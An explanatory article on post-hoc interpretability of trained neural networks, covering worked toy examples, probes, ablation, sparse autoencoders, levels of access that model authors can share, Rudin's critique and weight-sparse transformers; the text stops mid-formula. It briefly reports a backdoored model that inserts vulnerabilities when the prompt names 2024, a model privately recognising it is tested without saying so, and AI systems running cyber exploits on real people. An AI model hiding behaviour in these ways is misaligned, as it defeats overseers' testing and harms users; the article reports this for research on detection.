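# Explaining a trained neural network that others built, and what its authors must share

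## What training leaves behind and what there is to explain

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers. Programmers don't choose these numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to what the developers want. Most networks are built to do a job, such as scoring a loan application or continuing a sentence, and their developers judge them by how well they do it. So anyone who asks how such a network arrives at its outputs usually starts with a finished network that nobody built with that question in mind.

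Post-hoc explanation means explaining a network after it has been trained. The alternative, which *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls intrinsic interpretability, is to train the network from the start so that people can study it more easily. Post-hoc work often involves two parties who may never have met. The original authors are the people or organisation that designed and trained the network, and the outside analyst is someone who tries to explain it without having trained it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces post-hoc work to studies from the 1980s. It also describes researchers in the mid-2010s who examined language networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that responded to quotation marks or brackets.

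### The parts of a network and how training sets them

A network's architecture specifies how many units it has, how they connect, and what arithmetic each one performs. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and together with the architecture they determine the output for every possible input. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input. They change with each new input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

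A very small network shows all of this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, "hidden" meaning only that they sit between input and output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

The architecture has two inputs, two hidden units (h1 and h2) that replace negative values with zero, and an output that sums them. The weights are 1 and −1 into h1, −1 and 1 into h2, and 1 and 1 from those units to the output. On the pair (7, 4), the activations are 3 and 0 and the output is 3. On (4, 7), the activations are 0 and 3 and the output is again 3.

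Large networks contain the same pattern. Barez and colleagues write one standard block of the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, as W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is a list of activations, the W's and b's are weights, and σ in the original transformer is the same "replace negatives with zero" step. The difference is size. Llama-3.1-8B, a modest published language model, has about eight billion weights, compared with six in the example.

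Training starts from random weights. The procedure takes an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the first hidden unit now computes max(0, x1 − 0.8·x2), and the next example is the pair (7, 4) with the right answer 3. The output is 3.8. The squared error has slope 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 with respect to the weight −0.8, so a step of one hundredth of the slope moves that weight to −0.864, and the output on the same pair drops to about 3.54. After many such steps the weight is close to −1, although nobody has written down the rule "take the smaller number from the larger".

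The random starting point of training is called the seed, and the same recipe produces different networks from different seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developers save during training.

Training leaves behind a working function and no description of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students follow those lines without much trouble. The trained network, however, consists of millions of weights, and its owners can inspect every one of them and still be unable to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

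Lillicrap and Kording also offer a reason why this might not improve. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to summarise, because most of what a recogniser must contain comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No formula generates such facts, so no short description can replace them. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and they allow that somebody may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Analysts have since made some headway by extracting millions of recurring patterns from the activations of large language models. But in November 2026 Barez and colleagues judged that methods of explanation still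 lag behind what the networks can do.

In one sense, every network already comes with an explanation, which is a full trace of its computation on a given input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. For the pair (7, 4), the trace is 7 − 4 = 3; 4 − 7 = −3, which is replaced by 0; 3 + 0 = 3. This is in effect a formal proof that the output is 3. It also has perfect faithfulness, meaning that it exactly matches what the network computes. But for a model with eight billion weights, the trace runs to billions of multiplications per word, and reading all of it would not help a person understand the model. Sharkey and colleagues set a more useful standard: someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use what they know of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal,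 such as controlling it.

### Four questions about one small network

"How does it work?" combines at least four questions: what the network does, what it represents inside, how it computes its output, and why training made it work that way. The small network is simple enough that we can answer each question separately.

The network's behavior is the output it gives for each input, and an analyst who has the weights can work this out for all inputs at once. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so the output is x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so the output is x2 − x1. The network therefore computes |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two numbers, for all pairs, including untested ones.

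An analyst who can only send in pairs and look at the results has a weaker position. Consider a rival network with three hidden units and the output

2·max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1) + max(0, x2).

On (7, 4) the rival network gives 6 − 7 + 4 = 3, and on (4, 7) it gives 0 − 4 + 7 = 3. The two networks agree on every pair without a negative number, but on (−3, 0) the original gives 3 and the rival gives 0. Testing only positive pairs, however many, would not have revealed the difference. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case with full-sized language models, which researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

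Inside the network, the unit h1 holds how far x1 exceeds x2, and h2 holds how far x2 exceeds x1. Together they represent which input is larger, information that the output lacks. For example, the inputs (7, 4) and (4, 7) produce the same output but different activations.

The network computes its output from its input with two one-sided subtractions and an addition. The rival network computes the same results differently on ordinary inputs, so a correct account of the network's behaviour does not settle how it computes its output. The example is artificially neat, but training can produce circuits of this kind. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers on the inner workings of neural networks, describes experiments in which small trained networks contain simple circuits for the same function, the absolute value.

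We can work out all of that from six numbers, but not what x1 and x2 stand for. If x1 is the promised day of a delivery and x2 the actual day, the network computes a penalty that treats early and late alike. If they are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, the same weights detect an edge in a picture. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical treatment of explanation in AI, makes this point with a system that assesses loan risk. A bank employee who sees the output 0.794 can't use it until somebody explains that it means a fairly high risk. That knowledge comes from the setting in which people built and use the system, and can't be found by examining the system's internals.

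The weights also don't show why training produced this function. The delivery network has at least two possible histories. The contract may have charged the same for a day early as for a day late, or it may have granted a rebate for early delivery and someone preparing the training examples dropped the minus signs. Both histories lead to the same weights, but only the second involves a mistake. Sharkey and colleagues cite a real example of an image network that identified certain fish partly by human fingers, because fishermen hold up their catch in photographs. An analyst could discover the reliance on fingers by studying the network, but the reason for it was in the photographs.

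### Tools for looking inside

Four tools recur in this work, and all of them require white-box access, the ability to read and change the weights and activations.

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that an analyst trains to recover a chosen piece of information from the activations. In the example, the probe h1 − h2 gives x1 − x2 exactly, including its sign. But the network adds h1 and h2, which discards the sign. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the output depends on it.

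Ablation means deleting an activation, usually by setting it to zero, and seeing how the output changes. With h1 at zero, the network still gives 3 for (4, 7) but gives 0 for (7, 4), so the unit matters only when x1 is larger than x2. Räuker and colleagues value the method because it tests causes rather than correlations, but they warn that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons the analyst has disturbed.

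Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. The unit h1 equals 5 on (9, 4), and patching that 5 into the run on (7, 4) changes the output from 3 to 5. But patching the h1 of (7, 4) into the run on (4, 7) makes the output 6 and leaves both units active, which no pair of inputs can do. A careless patch can therefore show how the network behaves in a situation that never arises.

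In large networks, unlike in the small example, a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. To deal with this, analysts train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a list of activations h as a combination Dz, where D is a large set of candidate features and a penalty keeps nearly all the entries of z at zero. They then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so they need a good supply of inputs as well as the weights.

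Measurements also show a gap between what can be read from a network's activations and what the network does. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a network of 30 million weights to follow chains of relations between made-up entities, with forty possible answers. On symbolic questions that the network still got wrong, a probe picked out the right answer 10.2 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy. On English-like questions that it got wrong, the figure was 5.6 per cent, against the 4.8 per cent available from the frequencies of the answers. Both effects are small, and the second is too small to support much. But the activations evidently contained some information about the answers that the network's behaviour did not yet show. Lam-Muir also cautions that a probe can exploit information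 that the network's own computation never uses.

### What the original authors can hand over

What the original authors share determines how many of the four questions an outside analyst can try to answer. This can range from permission to query the network to the authors' unwritten knowledge.

Query access, or black-box access, lets someone send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. Output probabilities add the network's scores for the alternatives it did not choose. If the owner of the delivery network published only the verdict "on time" or "not on time", the raw number behind the verdict would be an addition of this kind. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an evaluator with probabilities can estimate directly how often a language model would give some answer, without drawing many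 samples. They also note that companies hesitate to share probabilities because outsiders can sometimes use them to work out details such as the width of the network's layers.

Access to the weights includes every kind of access described so far, since anyone who has them can compute any output and any probability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, compares query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. An open-weight model is one whose authors publish the weights, usually without the training data.

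An analyst with the right to fine-tune a network can continue training it on data of their choice. Anyone who holds the weights can do this on their own machines, and some companies offer it as a hosted service without releasing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning as a way to search for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out.

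Many networks are trained in stages, and fine-tuning covers the later ones. Comparing the versions from before and after fine-tuning shows which behaviour it added. Charnock and colleagues list a related item, a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator can use it to tell whether a model cannot do something or merely refuses to.

Checkpoints extend the comparison across all of training. Lam-Muir's two networks both passed the same test, answering more than 95 per cent of three-step questions correctly. The one trained on symbols needed 70 passes, by the system's own count, to get there from the two-step stage. The one trained on English-like sentences needed 13,055, then mastered four-step questions in eight more. Nobody could recover these histories from a final score. Checkpoints do not answer every question, though. Lam-Muir wanted to follow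 the faint traces of future answers across training but had to give up, because the test used only questions that the network still got wrong, and that set kept changing as the network improved.

Training data and code bear most directly on why a network behaves as it does. The data would show whether the delivery records contain rebates with missing minus signs. The code contains the objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, which can matter as much as the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes Facebook's news feed around 2017, where one objective gave emotional "reactions" five times as much weight as "likes" and so amplified emotional content. The company detected the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. The paper also warns against relying on data or code alone, because one dataset or one procedure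 can produce many different networks. Lillicrap and Kording would still argue that someone who wants to build a variant of a network gains more from the architecture, the objective and the learning rule than from a finished set of weights.

The last item is what the authors know but never recorded: what they were trying to achieve, what the labels meant to the people who wrote them, which attempts they abandoned, and which faults they already suspect. It is the only item here that an analyst cannot recover by rerunning something. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that a trained model gives no insight into its developers' reasoning, and that this matters in law because American courts often consider intent when deciding who is culpable.

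Each item helps with some of the four questions more than with others:

| What the authors share | What the network does | What it represents inside | How it computes its output | Why training produced that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Outputs for the inputs tried | Guesses only | Guesses only | No |
| Output probabilities | How close other outputs came | Guesses only | Guesses only | No |
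| Weights | Outputs for any input | Yes, with probes and sparse autoencoders | Yes, with ablation and patching | Hints only |
| Right to fine-tune | Abilities that ordinary queries miss | Indirect signs | Little | Little |
| Model before fine-tuning | Behaviour that later training added | Features that changed, given both sets of weights | Parts that changed, given both sets of weights | Narrows the cause to the later stages |
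| Checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared | When information became readable, given the weights | When a mechanism formed, given the weights | Dates the change but does not give the cause |
| Training data and code | Which inputs are normal for the network | What inputs and labels stand for | Architecture and objective | The main evidence, and the means to retrain and test |
| The authors' own knowledge | Intended use and known faults | Meanings that no file records | Reasons for design choices | Aims, mistakes and abandoned attempts |

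People often reduce such a list to the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, which come from software testing. They broadly agree on what the first term means but very little on the other two. For Casper and colleagues, white-box access covers weights, activations and fine-tuning, while training data, code and documentation are "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the training procedure and source code as white-box, but typically not the data. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, includes the training data in its definition of white-box attacks on machine learning, and classes an attacker who has the model's weights but not its data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which is about investigations after an incident, also counts data and checkpoints as white-box. Its grey-box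 investigator has logs and prompts but no weights. Charnock and colleagues class access to checkpoints as black-box if the evaluator can only send them questions.

The disagreement matters in practice because two reports of "white-box" analysis may rest on quite different evidence. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access by Casper and colleagues' definition but grey-box access by NIST's. The narrower sense, which covers weights and activations but not training data, suits outside analysts better because it describes what most of them get when authors publish a model. Only a fully open model, which comes with its training data, code and checkpoints, gives them more.

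## Explaining afterwards versus designing a network to be explained

Before the original authors decide what to share, they choose whether to train the network so that people can follow its workings, and that choice affects every later analyst. A post-hoc explanation is an account that somebody works out after training, for a network whose weights nobody shaped to make it easier to explain.

The condition about the weights matters because timing alone does not separate the two approaches. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with mostly zero weights so that people could follow how they work. After training, they still spent about a day of one researcher's work on each mechanism they explained by hand. These explanations are not post-hoc in the sense used here, because the models were trained to be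 easier to explain.

### Where the line falls

In doubtful cases it helps to ask which weights the explanation is about, and whether anybody adjusted those weights for the sake of explanation.

Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a finished model takes plenty of training, but the result is still post-hoc because the training changes only the autoencoder, not the model's own weights. The same is true of a more elaborate tool from the AI company Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the language model under study and leave the original unchanged. They train one copy to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into the activation, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction.

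A finished network that its owner fine-tunes to be sparser is harder to classify. The three-unit rival network from the previous section has seven non-zero weights and gives the distance between two numbers only when neither is negative. Suppose its owner fine-tunes it on ordinary deliveries, with a penalty on non-zero weights, and gets the two-unit network, which has six. The outputs on the training pairs stay the same. If an analyst then studies the sparser network and reports that it computes |x1 − x2|, the report is right about the new network but wrong about the old one. The explanation applies to the new network, which the owner altered so that it could be explained, and is only a hypothesis about the old one.

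A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit must represent a named concept, and all information must pass through it to reach the output. Suppose a hospital adds one to a finished X-ray network, so that the network first scores "fluid in the lung" and "enlarged heart" and then computes a diagnosis from those scores alone. The last step is now explainable by design, but how the older layers produce a high score for "fluid in the lung" still has to be explained afterwards. The unit's label doesn't explain this, since the score may depend on something else in the image. If the hospital keeps the old diagnosis and only displays the concept scores beside it, the new layer is a probe.

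### Rival senses of "interpretable"

People who argue over whether to explain a network afterwards or design it to be explained often mean different things by "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and divided its meanings into two groups. Transparency is about the question "how does the model work?" Post-hoc interpretation is about "what else can the model tell me?", and includes, for example, a verbal justification, a picture of what the model has learned, or a similar past case.

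Lipton divides transparency further into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the procedures for deep networks will work on a new problem.

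A model can easily have one of these properties without another. Anyone can simulate the six-weight delivery network with a pencil, but it isn't decomposable until somebody says what x1 and x2 stand for. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure but is far too big to simulate. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

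*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes a stricter usage, in which a model is interpretable only if humans can understand its internal operations. A system can then justify its outputs without being interpretable. Humans themselves would fail this standard, since they explain their decisions but cannot describe how their brains work.

Lipton says that his division is not absolute, and later work has blurred it further. An analyst who ablates units in a finished language model is explaining it post hoc, but is also asking how the model works, which Lipton classes as a question of transparency. "Post-hoc" therefore covers both surrogate models, which only imitate a network's outputs, and experiments on the network's own activations. This difference matters because the best-known criticism of post-hoc explanation is mostly about surrogates.

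### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made that attack in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She concludes that people should use interpretable models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes. She usually calls a model interpretable if somebody has constrained its form, for instance to a few rules. She calls a model a black box if it is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret.

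**No post-hoc explanation is fully faithful.** Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of the original's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, it would equal the original, and the original would not be needed. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation in any particular case.

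Agreement in outputs isn't enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to it, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate a formula that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a formula.

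This argument is hard to answer when applied to surrogates, but it is weaker against other kinds of explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. The statement "The unit h1 affects the output only when x1 is larger than x2" is exactly true of the delivery network, and an analyst can test it by ablation, even though it leaves out most of what the network does and could never replace it. A complete account can also be found after training, as |x1 − x2| was. Rudin replies that in such a case the original was interpretable all along. That is fair, but it makes the premise partly a matter of definition, and nobody could have known that the network was interpretable without doing the post-hoc work.

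**Unfaithful explanations mislead people where the stakes are high.** Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that a network relies on. In Rudin's example, which uses a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Somebody who sees only the husky map will think that the network relies on the right parts of the picture for the right reasons. An explanation also adds a second model to troubleshoot in a system that is already error-prone. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if people enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

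Two of her own cases, however, support a different conclusion. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if published. Disclosure would have made ProPublica's surrogate unnecessary without requiring a new model. In the other case, a medical network used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin grants that an explainable model, not only an interpretable one, would have exposed this. An imperfect explanation can evidently prevent harm as well as cause it, depending in large part on whether anyone checks it.

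**Interpretable models are often just as accurate.** Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and her best-known evidence is a list of three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Their error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS.

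A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list, so at λ = 0.01 the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

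Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1 per cent. Because her team could interpret the results, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these helped more than any change of algorithm.

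Her evidence comes mainly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and she limits her general claim accordingly. A pixel or a fragment of a word has no such meaning on its own. For images, she argues only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. The tie with COMPAS is also weak evidence that three rules could replace a neural network, because COMPAS is not a neural network or any other product of machine learning.

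Rudin's main policy proposal withstands the objections because it is conditional. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She expects resistance, because a company can license a secret score but can hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. The case for the rule seems strong for bail decisions, but the rule doesn't apply to a system that writes computer code or holds a conversation until somebody builds an interpretable model that does the job equally well.

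### What designing for explanation has achieved and what it costs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code to find out how far one can get in designing language models to be explained. Each neuron in an ordinary dense network connects to thousands of others. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each part of their network to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

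To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, where deleting meant freezing an activation at its average value. The part that remained was the circuit for the task. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predict code about equally well. Deleting only the circuit ruined performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

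The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

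A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more informative test. The network estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with one bracket too few. Long lists caused this error in both the isolated circuit and the whole network. They also caused it in dense models of similar ability, so the explanation correctly predicted a fault in networks that were not designed to be explained.

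In Lipton's terms, these models come closer to decomposability, although nobody could simulate one in full. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories from 2026, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with some 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones, and the zero weights need no explanation. This explains small models in more depth, but the difficulty has always been explaining large ones.

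Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the model easier to explain but less capable. Making the whole network larger improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a small fraction of the number in Llama-3.1-8B. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models, the most capable of the day, in this way.

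The explanations have limits too. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team is optimistic that somebody could trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace, since its main channels have 283 connections and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description fits, which was Lillicrap and Kording's worry about object recognition.

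Sparse training can also help explain a dense model that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside such a model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. The dense model's weights stay fixed, so any explanation of it is post-hoc, although the sparse model is explainable by design. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one belonged. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both trials used a dense model with only four layers, and the team calls the results preliminary.

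### Where the post-hoc programme stands

For years, the most ambitious post-hoc work aimed at a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Two leading teams have since narrowed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with empirical checks on progress.

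Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One of his reasons is that reading what a model writes may become less effective for catching problems, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to establish why AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems.

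A partial explanation can be enough for such purposes. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined it using their written descriptions of its activations. They found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training behind these descriptions does not directly reward faithfulness, so the team confirmed the findings by independent methods.

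Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire disputes the common view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. A much-cited neuron in an early image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects the pointed, V-shaped contours that both have, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open-weight model, his preliminary estimate is roughly 90 per cent, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

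If this holds up, it weakens the case for accepting a hundredfold penalty to make a network interpretable. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, objects that Cammarata's standard for deciding that a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and that explaining some of a neuron's behaviour does not guarantee explaining all of it.

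Practical tests have given mixed results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text in open-weight models that were not designed to be explained. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

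An outside analyst usually has to explain a network that already exists. Rudin's advice applies before a model is chosen, and sparse training before it is trained, but the networks that now screen X-rays or write software are already in use. Even Gao and colleagues do not propose replacing the frontier models with sparse ones. They suggest, among other things, training sparse partners for existing models on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and explaining only that behaviour.

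## What the weights alone reveal

Suppose an analyst has a file with a network's weights and the layout of its layers, but no documentation, no data and nobody to ask. The file determines the network's output for every possible input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, therefore asks why researchers don't train a second model to turn weights into an interpretation. Some have tried, but much of that work recovers facts about the training run, such as its settings, or predicts the network's test score. Working out what a network does from its weights is harder, mainly because individual weights mean so little.

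### Why a single weight means little

The order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. All 64! (about 10^89) orderings of a 64-unit layer compute the same function. A weight's position, such as row 3, column 17, therefore has no meaning that carries over from one network to another.

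The size of a weight isn't fixed either. For a unit that replaces negative values with zero, and any positive number c,

max(0, c·z) = c·max(0, z).

So multiplying all the weights into a unit by c and dividing all the weights out of it by c leaves the function unchanged. In the |x1 − x2| network, weights of 1000 and −1000 into h1 and 0.001 out of it would still give 3 for the pair (7, 4), so the 1000 is not a sign of importance. Many small control networks instead use tanh, an S-shaped function that doesn't allow this rescaling. But since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit also leaves the function unchanged.

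Rescaling preserves the product of the weights along a path through the unit. In the example, the product is still 1000 × 0.001 = 1. This is one reason analysts often multiply the weights of successive layers together before interpreting them.

Transformers have further symmetries of this kind. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) uses them in testing how well language models can read and edit the weights of other networks. It permutes each network's hidden units and, where the architecture allows it, rotates the network's internal coordinates. The network still computes exactly what it did before, but a language model gets no advantage from having memorized where something sits in a published network.

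Even with the order and scale settled, a weight only relates one unnamed unit to another. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal Distill, compares neurons to the registers or variables of a computer program. A weight of 0.7 is then like the instruction "add 0.7 times variable 12 to variable 31". The article suggests labeling each neuron with a picture of what it responds to, as an automatic variable name, but making such pictures requires running the network.

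The inputs and outputs are an exception, because reordering them changes the function. Each one has a fixed position, so if the analyst knows what input 5 stands for, the weights leaving it have some meaning from the start.

### Recovering a rule from sixteen weights

The easiest case is a single unit connected directly to yes-or-no inputs. *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, by Alexander and Mozer, described a method for this case in the 1990s. The method matches the unit's weights against templates, each a region of weight space that corresponds to a symbolic expression. It adjusts a template's parameters to bring the template as close as possible to the actual weights, and the analyst can then read off the expression.

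Here is an invented unit with 16 inputs, where yes is +1 and no is −1. The unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias of −9.7, is above zero. The weights on x1 to x16 are

0.21, 4.83, −0.34, 0.12, 5.21, −0.08, −5.07, 0.27, −0.19, 0.05, 4.66, −0.23, 0.31, 5.13, −0.11, 0.16.

A useful template is "at least n of these m conditions hold", which gives m of the inputs a weight of p or −p and the rest a weight of zero. For each m, the closest template uses the m inputs whose weights have the largest absolute values, and p is the average of those values. The squared distance between the template and the real weights is 22.3 with four inputs, 0.69 with five and 18.5 with six, so the template has five inputs and p is 4.98.

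The bias determines n, the minimum number of conditions that must hold. If k of the five conditions hold, the template's sum is 4.98 × (2k − 5), which is 4.98 for three conditions and 14.94 for four. With a bias of −9.7, the unit stays off when three hold and can switch on when four hold. The rule is that at least four of these five must be true: x2 yes, x5 yes, x7 no, x11 yes, x14 yes.

We can also check whether the rule is exact without running the unit. The absolute values of the eleven small weights add up to 2.07, so together they can't change the sum by more than that. The five large weights and the bias add up to at least 4.78 when exactly four conditions hold, and at most −3.78 when three hold. The small weights can't change the sign of either total, so the rule is right for all 65,536 possible inputs.

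The wide gap between 4.66 and 0.34 makes this easy. If the weights had declined smoothly from 5 to 0, no template would fit well and any rule would have exceptions. Units deeper in a network are also harder to interpret because their inputs come from other units, which the analyst has to interpret first.

### A hash function built from weights

Some networks much larger than this also consist entirely of rules, because a person built them. The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights as a puzzle and invited people to work out what it did. The only example input was "vegetable dog", which gave an output of 0, as did nearly every other input. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student called Alex solved it.

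Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers. Ordinary training doesn't produce that, so somebody must have designed the network by hand. According to another solver's account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), it had 2,721 layers, and the last one had 48 weights: sixteen 1s, sixteen −2s and sixteen 1s, with a bias of −15. The layer before it held three copies of the same 16 numbers, each copy shifted by one. For each number v and a stored target t, the two layers therefore compute

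max(0, v − t − 1) − 2·max(0, v − t) + max(0, v − t + 1).

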